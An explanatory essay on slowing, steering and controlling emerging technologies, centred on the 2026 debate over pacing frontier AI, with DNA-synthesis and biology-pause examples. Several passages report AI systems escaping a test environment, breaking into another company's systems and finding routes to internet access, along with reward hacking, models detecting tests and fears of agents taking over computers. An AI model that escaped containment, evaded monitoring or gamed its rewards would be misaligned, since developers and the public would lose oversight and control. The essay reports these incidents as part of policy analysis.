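# Slowing, steering and controlling the spread of emerging technologies under national security pressure

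## Three responses to a new technology: brake, steer or disembark

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay asking his own industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with him, according to TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over ‘AI doom’ fears* (2026). The American and Chinese governments rejected the idea. President Trump said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, while a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

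Emerging technologies are still developing fast, and their effects and military value are uncertain. AI is one today, and nuclear physics was one in 1940. A society that distrusts such a technology can slow it down, change its form and uses, or give it up. It can also let development continue and control who gets the result. These options work differently and fail for different reasons, but people often argue about them as if they were all one thing, "restraint".

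### The stages of a technology and four ways to act on it

Most technologies pass through the same overlapping stages. During research, people establish that something is possible. During development, they turn the finding into a working product or weapon and keep improving it. Deployment starts when someone uses it outside the laboratory. Diffusion is the spread of the technology, or of the knowledge behind it, to those who do not have it. Adoption is the uptake of a technology across an economy or armed force that already has access to it. Adoption can lag far behind diffusion. An army may own a new weapon for years before most of its units train with it. The frontier is the most capable version that anyone has at a given time.

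Braking, or slowing, means reducing the rate at which the frontier improves. It acts mainly on research and development, for instance through less funding or a compulsory wait between generations. People keep using what exists, and the frontier still advances. The 2026 term "pacing" means braking frontier AI so that safety work can keep up. A rule that only delays deployment is not braking in this strict sense, but it may still slow the frontier because developers lose revenue and the experience of seeing their product in use.

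Steering means changing which versions or uses of a technology people develop, though the overall speed may stay the same. It can happen at any stage, from choosing which research gets grants to setting rules on what a buyer may do with the finished product.

Disembarking means deciding not to build, keep or use a technology, alone or with others. A state can disembark before the technology exists or after decades of use. In a sequel from November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei wrote that he had come to ask how people should build AI, which is mostly a question about steering, as well as whether they should, which is a question about disembarking. A moratorium could be a brake or a way of disembarking, depending on whether anyone means to lift it.

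Diffusion control includes export controls, secrecy and restricted release. It changes who has the technology, but not how fast or in what direction the holder develops it. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, similarly distinguishes technologies that states can ban outright from those they can restrict to a small club, as they did with nuclear weapons.

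### One machine under four policies

Suppose a company sells a desktop machine that assembles DNA to order. The user types in a sequence and collects the molecule the next day. The current model makes only short stretches, but each new model makes longer ones with fewer errors. Hospitals want the machine for vaccines. A later model could also help someone make a pathogen.

The imaginary machine reflects a real worry. Trager describes how companies already "print" DNA for customers, and how most, but not all, voluntarily screen buyers and sequences. He expects the technology to become cheaper and more widely available, and the genomes of known pathogens, including smallpox, are already public.

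A government that wants to brake might forbid the company to sell a new model until independent laboratories have tested the previous one for two years. After ten years, the best machine would be several generations less advanced than it would otherwise have been, but anyone could still buy it, including the buyer everyone was worried about.

A government that wants to steer might instead require every DNA synthesis machine to check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and refuse any that match. The machines would improve as fast as before. How much safety this gives depends on the list, which will catch smallpox but may miss something new, and on how many suppliers comply. Trager points out that if most comply and a few do not, people with bad intentions will go to those few.

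To disembark, the government bans the desktop machine and buys back those already sold. The country loses the vaccines but removes only part of the danger, because other countries may keep the machine and a pathogen can cross borders.

Under diffusion control, the company develops the machine at full speed but sells it only to licensed laboratories, needs a permit for each export and keeps the design secret. The best machine in existence is then as capable as it would have been with no policy, but far fewer people own one. The remaining risks come from the licensed owners and from theft of the design.

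### The Collingridge dilemma

Anyone choosing among these options faces a timing problem called the Collingridge dilemma. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in 1980 in *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

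The legal scholar Edward Parson explains both halves of the Collingridge dilemma in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. A young technology keeps changing, and its effects depend on which products people make from it, how widely they sell them and how users change their habits around them. Information about those effects therefore comes late, when companies and customers already have an interest in the technology as it stands and resist changes to it. Collingridge called this condition entrenchment.

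Competition between firms or states makes entrenchment worse. In Genus and Stirling's summary of Collingridge's view, once all the competitors believe a particular design is the future, they try to perfect it and stop exploring alternatives. Collingridge also gave an example from energy planning, in which a choice became entrenched without competition. Planners assumed high growth in demand, to be safe, and built enough power stations to meet it. Consumers responded to the plentiful supply by using more, so the forecast came true and spending on efficiency continued to look like the riskier choice.

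Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply. He advised keeping several technical options open and distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, because mistakes in them take a long time to correct. The data centres that train frontier AI fit that description fairly well.

The dilemma is less binding than its starkest wording suggests, if Parson is right about the record of environmental and safety regulation. Regulators can predict much of the harm from even an unfamiliar engine because they already know the chemistry of its exhaust. Nobody can calculate every way that nuclear power or civil aviation might fail, but a limited number of competent organisations run these systems, almost nobody opposes strict safety rules for them, and engineers can add many layers of protection.

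Control can be strong even at the research stage, when people know least about a technology, because public agencies fund much of the work and the researchers are few and closely connected. In the 1970s biologists paused experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, while experts assessed the danger. The work then resumed under tighter laboratory rules, and the feared catastrophe did not happen. Parson only tentatively counts this as a success, because the researchers had so little knowledge that they may have judged the risk well or just been lucky.

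His hard cases matter more here. They include general capabilities with many uses, and broad fields that the public treats as one thing because they share a name. He counts AI and synthetic biology among these fields. A rule that targets such a field by name is likely to cover too much or too little, and developers can avoid it with a small design change.

The dilemma affects the timing of each option differently. Disembarking is easiest before anyone depends on the technology, but the evidence for doing so is also weakest then. Steering is also easier early on, while designs can still change, but someone has to guess which version will turn out to be dangerous. Parson recommends acting early anyway, with rules that regulators can tighten, loosen or redirect as they learn. This approach suits steering better than a complete ban, because a ban also ends the experience that would show regulators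 whether to lift it.

Braking responds more directly to the dilemma. It can lengthen the period in which people have begun to see the effects and can still change course. This works only if somebody uses the time to study the effects and dependence doesn't build up in the meantime. If a government slows development at the frontier while firms everywhere rebuild their business around the current version, the technology becomes entrenched about as soon as it would have otherwise.

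Acting early probably matters most for diffusion control. Trager, writing about autonomous weapons, argues that keeping a capability from spreading may be much easier than destroying it later or preventing people from using what they know. Export controls on a design achieve nothing once everyone has copied it, while slowing development still delays later advances even if it starts late.

### Speed as a problem in itself

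Collingridge was concerned with when people act, but other writers treat the speed of change as a harm in itself, which is an argument for braking in particular. The futurist Alvin Toffler made this argument famous in *Future Shock* (1970), where he warned of a "massive adaptational breakdown" unless people learned to control the rate of change in their own lives and in society. Decades later Healey, who works on cyber security, took up Toffler's argument in Boston Review. He wrote that companies in his field keep introducing hardware and software that specialists know to be deeply insecure. He wanted deceleration treated as a serious option, and reported that such proposals usually get the reply, "If America stops innovating, others will get ahead of us."

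Gabe and Shimi (2026) argue in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology* that destructive uses of a new technology are easier to find than constructive ones, because destroying is easier than building. Each new technology therefore brings a period of shock, which lasts until laws, norms and institutions can handle the bad uses. If shocks arrive faster than institutions can adapt, the damage accumulates.

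This is plausible, but it leaves open how fast is too fast, and Healey concedes that Toffler may have painted too gloomy a picture. Someone overwhelmed by change in general also gains little if one field slows down and nine others do not. The argument is more convincing for a technology that drives progress in other fields, or that speeds up its own development, as Amodei believes AI now does.

### Dual use, the security dilemma and securitisation

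The reply that others will get ahead brings in rivals, and with them some vocabulary from security policy.

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. For example, a laboratory that can use a gene-synthesis machine to assemble viral DNA for a vaccine may also be able to assemble it for a weapon. Dual use means that more is lost by giving a technology up, and it makes controls harder to target. Parson observes that when the harm depends on the use, controls on the technology itself are difficult to enact and may miss the harmful uses, while controls on use require the authorities to monitor far more people.

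A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and prompt it to respond. For example, one country might build a large gene-synthesis programme to prepare vaccines against a biological attack. Its neighbour cannot see inside the laboratories, fears they are making weapons and starts its own programme. The first country takes this as proof that it was right to worry, and an arms race begins that neither wanted. Trager adds that states in such a dilemma may deploy a technology without adequate safety testing in order to compete.

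Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival, which justifies setting ordinary political rules aside. The term applies whether or not the threat is real. Opponents in a debate over a technology can both start to securitise it. TechRadar quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", and Amodei as writing, in the same essay that asked for a slowdown, that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. Securitisation is complete only when officials use such language to get around something that would normally bind them, such as a court ruling or a required safety test.

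### Where the categories blur

The four options describe effects, and a single measure can have several. Amodei's plan, as AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* describes it, includes an international ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons, which is steering. It also includes a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which is a brake, and tests before release, which steer by catching dangerous models and brake by taking time. An export ban on advanced chips counts as diffusion control if the frontier is outside the country that cannot buy them, because the ban may slow that country's progress but does not slow the frontier.

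Disembarking also means something different for a person, a state and the world. East (2026), in *You Don't Have to Use AI*, argues for personal refusal, calling it "the Bartleby Option" after the clerk in Herman Melville's story who would prefer not to. Someone who takes that option changes their own life, but other people keep using the technology. A state that gives up a weapon is in a harder position, because it still has to live beside states that kept theirs. Cold Takes' *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny*, a related scheme for sorting efforts to improve the world, places everyone on one ship, and none of its five options is to leave. That image fits a state with an armed rival better than disembarking does. A technology goes out of use altogether only if everyone able to build it gives it up, and even then the knowledge survives, so someone has to keep checking that nobody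 has started again.

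## Slowing development: methods, reasons and costs

The company heads who asked for a slower pace in autumn 2026 did not want to give up AI. In his November essay, Amodei called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but argued in the same paragraph that developers should slow down. These positions are compatible because a pause temporarily stops improvement at the frontier, while slowing only makes the rate of improvement lower than it would otherwise have been.

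A company can also hold back a model it has already finished. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from release between February and June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this probably used up a good part of a lead of several months, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. But a developer can still use an unreleased model in its own research. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also distinguishes delaying release from slowing development, and does not count longer safety testing before release as pacing.

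Progress may also be slow because nobody has put much effort in. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould could kill bacteria, yet nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although about 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses in 1930 alone. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, takes this as evidence that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people assume. Such neglect delays the frontier as deliberate slowing would, but nobody uses the time to prepare, and one determined investor can end it. Grace uses "slowing" more broadly than most, and includes moving people and money from risky research to safer research, which is steering.

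### Methods and what they act on

In a voluntary moratorium, the people doing the work agree to stop some of it. This needs no law and can start within days, but it doesn't bind anyone who disagrees. A moratorium among companies may also break competition law. Six days after Amodei's September essay, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They alleged that the companies had agreed on a slowdown that would hold back the products the subscribers were paying for, according to Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026). Amodei had conceded in his essay that some useful forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

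A company that acts alone avoids this problem. The philosopher Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, describes two ways to slow down alone. A leading company can "burn a lead", which means using its head start for safety work without falling behind, but this gains only as much time as the lead itself. It can also drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind. The remaining developers are then as dangerous as before, although the company can still publish safety research for them to use.

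A funding pause takes effect quickly when one funder pays for most of a field, as governments do in parts of biology, but it doesn't affect work that others finance. Private companies pay for most frontier AI development, so a government that stopped its own AI grants would have little effect on it.

Licensing requires companies to get permission before they proceed. Carlsmith thinks it reasonable to withhold that permission until a neutral third party has certified that a company meets clear safety standards, with evidence at least as detailed as regulators now require for nuclear power or commercial flight. How much this slows a company depends on how long the evidence takes to produce and whether regulators can judge it. One objection Grace collects is that regulators understand advanced AI too poorly to do so.

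Checkpoints tied to capability slow development only when safety work falls behind. Developers agree in advance that a model above some level of capability requires certain safeguards, and they stop at that level until the safeguards exist. The hard parts are measuring capability and deciding who judges the safeguards.

Limits on compute, the processing power used to train and run models, restrict a physical input. Carlsmith sees compute as a major source of leverage because it comes from a very specific supply chain. But such limits may slow development less than they seem to. ChinaTalk points out that each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the one before. If each step took ten times more, a company that gave up half its computers would fall back by only about a third of a step. Better algorithms also reduce the compute a developer needs. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's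 Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. California's frontier AI law applies only to models above that figure, so a limit set at that threshold would have missed most of that year's Claude models.

Other proposals target the use of AI to improve AI. Developers call the extreme case recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors without people driving each step. Amodei wants a law that makes companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to build the next one. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* reports that he compares the wait to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the chain reaction in check. Even if AI could build its successor instantly, the wait would limit a company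 to four to six rounds of self-improvement a year.

An October 2026 proposal for a "hardwired" pause would rely on chips built so that they cannot train new models. If these chips ran existing models as well as ordinary chips do, people could keep using AI while frontier development was paused, and inspectors would not have to examine what each data centre was computing. The plan would not affect the general-purpose chips that companies already own, so someone would still have to find those and either monitor them or take them out of service.

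### The argument for delay

Safety knowledge takes time to acquire. Carlsmith argues that at each stage of AI development, people have to learn enough to make the next stage safe, and that they fail if they run out of time at any stage. He considers it very important that AI systems can do much of this research, but thinks the amount of time they get still matters.

A simple model illustrates the tradeoff in slowing development. Suppose capability rises by *c* levels a year and safety knowledge grows by *s* units a year. When developers reach level *C*, they have *s* × *C* / *c* units of knowledge. If they halve *c*, they reach each level with twice as much safety knowledge, but they also spend twice as long there, exposed to any danger it brings.

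Slowing development to half speed reduces the total risk of catastrophe only if it cuts the yearly risk by more than half. Suppose a certain level of development takes a year to pass through at full speed and carries a 4% chance of catastrophe during that year. At half speed it takes two years. If the extra knowledge cuts the yearly chance to 2%, the total is still about 4%. If the yearly chance falls to 1%, the total falls to about 2%, but if it falls only to 3%, the total rises to about 6%.

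That condition is demanding, but it applies only to dangers that build up over time, such as criminals misusing a model that is already on sale. Other dangers arise mostly when developers train or first run a more capable system. Waiting extra months before that step adds little to these dangers, so even a modest gain in knowledge is worth having. Loss of control over a new system seems closer to the second kind, and advocates of pacing talk about it most.

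The model also assumes that safety knowledge grows at a steady rate, which is probably wrong. Amodei thinks the proposals to pause AI in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous AI. He thinks current models teach researchers far more, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. If he is right, a month of delay is worth more now than in 2023.

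OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, worries that training methods may advance faster than alignment research. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he says AI could produce an avalanche of advances in training methods as soon as 2027. He expects AI to speed up alignment research as well, but probably not enough to make it safe to use those advances fully.

None of this proves that developers should slow down today. Carlsmith is more confident that they should be able to slow down. He calls developing this ability "building the brakes", which means having the laws, monitoring and agreements ready in case stronger evidence of danger turns up.

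### Objections and replies

Slowing a technology can cause progress to accumulate and then arrive all at once, a problem known as overhang. If companies are barred from training stronger AI models but keep improving their algorithms, they accumulate advances they cannot yet use. When the limit ends, or a company breaks it, those advances can bring capabilities close to where they would have been without the limit. Theft or a leak could also give the advances to someone else before then. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that almost every way of slowing AI has this problem. A company that moves its computers from capability research to safety research can move them back, and one that withholds finished models can release them together.

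A jump of this kind would be most harmful if it came late, because developers would rush through the levels where time is most valuable. Larsen and colleagues reply that an overhang does net harm only if the later speed-up outweighs the time gained earlier, and that governments or companies can lift limits gradually or keep them in place. They also propose restricting research on training algorithms, so that less unused progress builds up. This answers the objection in principle, but inspectors would find an algorithm far harder to locate than a data centre, because it can be a few lines of code or an idea in someone's head.

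People also object that the most careful companies would slow down most. Grace traces this argument to the blogger Scott Alexander, who worried that pressure from safety advocates would mainly discourage the friendliest and most cautious companies and leave the reckless ones in front. OpenAI has said that its own pause in September hurt it competitively. The usual reply is that limits should bind everyone. Domestic regulation could bind all the companies in one country, and Carlsmith is more hopeful about it than about international restraint, though he is still fairly pessimistic. Infobae's columnist observes that, by the companies' own account, they lose customers if they slow down alone but not if they all slow down together. That helps explain why they want a common rule, and also why outsiders suspect them of wanting less competition. Foreign rivals are a harder problem. In *Why the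 US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei as accepting that the American lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down.

Delay can also harm people. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Grace notes that American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nobody knows whether an earlier vaccine would have worked, but even a poor one might have saved many lives. Supporters of pacing can answer that patients keep the benefits of existing models and wait only a little longer for those of new ones, whereas nobody can undo a catastrophe. That is a good argument for a delay of a year or two, but it gets weaker with every further year, and the strep A case shows that a precaution can last for decades.

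Finally, faster progress may lower risk. Advanced AI might help to prevent pandemics or nuclear war, so its earlier arrival would mean fewer years of exposure to those dangers. Suppose they add up to a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year and AI would remove them completely. A two-year delay then adds 0.2 percentage points of risk, and is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than that. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the size of the risk from AI, since someone who puts it at several per cent will readily accept the delay and someone who thinks it negligible will not. Grace also reports the view that fast progress now makes later progress smoother, which is the overhang objection again.

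Carlsmith's own main worries are political. Many international schemes for restraint would concentrate control over AI in a few hands, and he is unsure whether they would reduce danger overall. Badly judged restraint could also give authoritarian governments an advantage, or provoke a backlash without making anyone safer.

### Two pauses in biology

In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two types of experiment with recombinant DNA. The first would give bacteria new genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins, and the second would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. Other work in molecular biology continued. Researchers appear to have respected the request, although nobody could enforce it.

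About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should happen next. The request had by then lasted about seven months. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment, and that a few experiments were too dangerous to do at all. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, turned this into official guidelines in June 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the evidence became more reassuring.

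The pause on gain-of-function research lasted longer and settled less. In this research, scientists change a pathogen in ways that may make it more dangerous, to learn how it could evolve. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. It also asked researchers who already had funding for such experiments to stop voluntarily. Officials later exempted some of the affected projects.

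During the pause, the government commissioned a study of risks and benefits, and its biosecurity advisers made recommendations in 2016. Privately funded laboratories, and foreign ones without American money, could continue their work throughout. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and required proposals for the most dangerous experiments to pass a review before receiving funding. Scientists continued to disagree about which experiments counted as gain-of-function research, and in May 2025 an executive order again suspended federal funding for dangerous work of this kind.

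Both pauses covered a short list of experiments in a field where one funder had great influence, and both ended in rules for resuming the work. Neither offers much evidence about a long pause across a whole industry, but they do show that specialists will accept a delay when they can see its purpose. At Asilomar, the scientists had the concrete task of matching precautions to experiments, and they finished it within days.

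### Requests and pauses in AI since 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Thousands of people signed, but no leading developer announced a pause. Two months later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, suggested an agreed annual limit on the growth of the most powerful AI and an international agency like the one for nuclear energy, according to Infobae.

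In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of checkpoints tied to capability. In February 2026 it withdrew its unilateral commitments to pause. Fortune (2026) reported that by June it would support a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories near the frontier, in several countries, stopped under the same conditions. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he did not believe this was a genuine call to slow down. The condition is at least consistent with the worry that careful developers lose out to their rivals, but a promise that depends on every rival requires nothing of Anthropic until they all agree.

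Attitudes to slowing AI development changed over the summer. In July a group of OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August AI company staff signed a letter in favour of a slower pace, and on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents that misbehaved in a similar way could take over computers across the entire internet.

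OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, when an internal model in training got online although it should have had no connection. It reached another company's chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models and used AI agents to look for weaknesses in its training environments. It had kept a few connections open for purposes such as logging, and the agents found a way to get some form of internet access through almost every one. OpenAI resumed training after 11 days, this time without any internet access. It did stop work and fix a real fault, but 11 days is short even by the standards of AI, and the pause was closer to a repair than to a deliberate slowing of development.

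Anthropic's postponement looks more like a slowdown. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Amodei said that the company wanted to improve alignment and protection against model theft, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Dozens of engineers have moved from capability work to safety and security, and more than 100 others are following, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continue, which will make up for part of the delay. Anthropic will postpone pretraining further if the safety work is not good enough by January.

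Outsiders can check very little of this. Tech Trenches, whose author is scornful of the whole campaign, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date and that the company alone decides when the work is good enough. Anthropic had also disclosed the delay to investors on 26 October, as a business risk in the prospectus for its stock market listing. This is some evidence that the delay is real, as the author admits, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties.

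The company is also testing a shorter version of Amodei's waiting period. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that for 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable, though security and safety research may go ahead. The two kinds of research are hard to separate, and Anthropic decides which is which. Independent evaluators with the same access as employees could check those decisions, and Anthropic has begun to let some in. Zvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have so far given such evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

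Amodei wants Congress to make all this compulsory. His five principles for legislation include the 60- to 90-day wait, risk assessments before a company trains a new frontier model or uses one internally, and government power to block training when safety standards lag behind a model's abilities. A law would remove the weakness of the voluntary version, which lets companies choose their own dates.

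### The dispute over a yardstick

A few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared on 30 November, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and would raise those limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate. For the first threshold, they would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. They suggest perplexity as a possible measure but, as Infobae notes, name no number, date or referee.

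Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers take the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, average these over the passage and reverse the sign:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(next token)

The result, L, is the loss, and perplexity is e to the power of L. Lower is better for both. OpenAI measured its models' loss on its own computer code. The loss fell from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to 0.91 with GPT-4, and to about 0.76 with the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. With natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from about 37% with GPT-3.5 to 47% with the mathematics model. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but he does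 not know which ones.

Pachocki wants developers to agree not to go below a certain loss until monitoring has reached a specific milestone. Loss is attractive as a measure because it has tracked general ability through several generations of models, while ordinary tests became too easy and dropped out of use. He also lists its weaknesses: laboratories measure it on different data, it corresponds to no task anyone cares about, and nobody knows how low it can go. It also misses progress that comes after pretraining.

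On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes OpenAI's figures and publishes Anthropic's own, but argues that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. His main evidence concerns progress after pretraining. He compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the numbers:

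| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Kaplan attributes such gains to large-scale reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable. Three Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, also had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

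Kaplan also worries that developers might respond to a limit by relying more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximise its score by any means. Anthropic's automated tests find slightly less misaligned behaviour in its larger pretrained models than in its smaller ones, so a cap might restrict the safer part of training. Kaplan acknowledges that this evidence is shaky because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

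Developers could also cheat. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite and it complies with any loss limit. Auditors would catch that trick, but probably not every subtler one. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a loss limit with an independent referee, because developers could add to it later. They doubt it would work for long by itself, since reinforcement learning on existing pretrained models may be enough to produce an AI researcher better than any human.

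Kaplan suggests combining a capability index for finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research, with outside auditors inside the companies to check the results. This covers the gap that the OpenAI figures reveal, but developers learn a model's capability score only once the model exists, whereas they can forecast its loss fairly well before training and so stay under a limit in advance.

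## Steering a technology toward safer forms and uses

A limit on loss or on a capability score covers every model that crosses it, whether its owner wants to design drugs or break into computers. Steering depends on telling such cases apart. People can change the order in which technologies arrive, choose among designs that do the same job, or restrict how a technology may be used. For the DNA machine described earlier, a government could pay for broad vaccines before the machines can make long sequences, require built-in screening, or let anyone own a machine but outlaw using it for weapons work.

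Changing the order in which technologies are developed requires research money and a good guess about the future. Choosing a safer design requires an alternative that works nearly as well. Restricting uses requires rules that others will obey, which between states usually means a treaty.

### Differential technology development

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Bostrom (2002) named the first of these strategies "differential technological development". He proposed delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biology, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors to come before biological weapons spread. He considered bans weak because somebody will probably develop any technology with large commercial potential, at least if it needs no rare materials or large factories, and because a single breach of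 a ban on a self-copying weapon could be fatal. He argued that people have more influence over how fast different technologies develop, and so over which comes first.

The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if none of them can be prevented forever. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg discusses Bostrom's conjecture that people will eventually obtain every important capability unless research effectively stops. He points out that vaccines could have come before long sea voyages. If they had, the New World might have escaped massive pandemics.

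Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) developed the idea for research funders and regulators in *Differential technology development*. They suggest delaying or halting technologies that increase risk and giving preference to safety, defensive and substitute technologies. A safety technology changes the risky technology itself, as a code lock on a nuclear warhead does. A defensive technology limits the harm without removing its source, as a vaccine does. A substitute gives the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

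Steering a technology works only if people can foresee its effects and influence its timing. Solar power is the best evidence that they can influence timing. According to Sandberg, the price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled. At that rate, ten doublings reduce the price to about 11% of the original (0.8¹⁰). Early buyers who overpay add to the total shipped, so modules become cheap sooner for everyone else.

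Sandberg argues from the history of code locks on nuclear weapons that safety technology often does little if it arrives late. American engineers began fitting the locks in the 1960s, but the armed forces resented them and took years to adopt them fully, and officers may have set the codes to all zeros.

Speeding up a protective technology also takes less agreement than holding back a dangerous one. Suppose any one of *n* independent groups could release something harmful, and each has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 65% for ten groups with a 10% chance of error each. Sandberg observes that the same calculation applies to funding a protective technology. If ten funders each have a 30% chance of seeing its value, the chance that at least one pays for it is 97%.

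### Direction and pace

In *Towards innovation democracy*, the science policy scholar Andy Stirling (2014) argues that policymakers treat innovation as a race along a single track. They ask whether to go forward, how fast, and who is winning, but they should also ask which way to go, what the alternatives are and who gets to decide. An economy can move quickly in a bad direction. Asbestos and leaded petrol damaged people's health, and the firms and countries that stayed with such products too long also became less competitive. Much of the 2026 argument about pacing is similarly narrow, since both sides picture one frontier and disagree about how fast to advance it.

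Stirling and Bostrom both favor steering technology, but they disagree about who should do it. Bostrom assumes that somebody can tell dangerous technologies from beneficial ones. Stirling thinks no purely scientific method can settle the best balance between directions of development, because people disagree about which benefits and harms count.

Bostrom calls a development "neutral" if it helps attack and defence equally, but welcomes it if it comes from "countries we identify as responsible", because it adds to their superiority over potential enemies. Since every government identifies itself as responsible, Washington and Beijing would each have a reason to speed up the same neutral technology if both followed this rule. Stirling's remedy is wider public participation in choosing directions, which suits farming or energy better than weapons research, where much of the work is secret.

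### Technologies that protect and threaten

A government that speeds up all vaccine development also speeds up some work that carries biosecurity risks. Much of the recent progress in vaccines has come from platforms, reusable methods that developers can adapt quickly to a new disease. Some platforms use modified viruses to carry genetic material into cells, and *Biosecurity risks associated with vaccine platform technologies* (2022) warns that this work may also inform the engineering of pathogens.

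Choosing among designs can steer a technology toward safer forms. *Insidious Insights* (Sandbrink, Alley and colleagues, 2022) recommends giving priority to vaccine delivery methods that use no virus. Patients still get their vaccines, and researchers learn less that would help an attacker. The choice has a drawback if a viral platform works better against a particular disease, but developers can at least compare the two designs on the same task.

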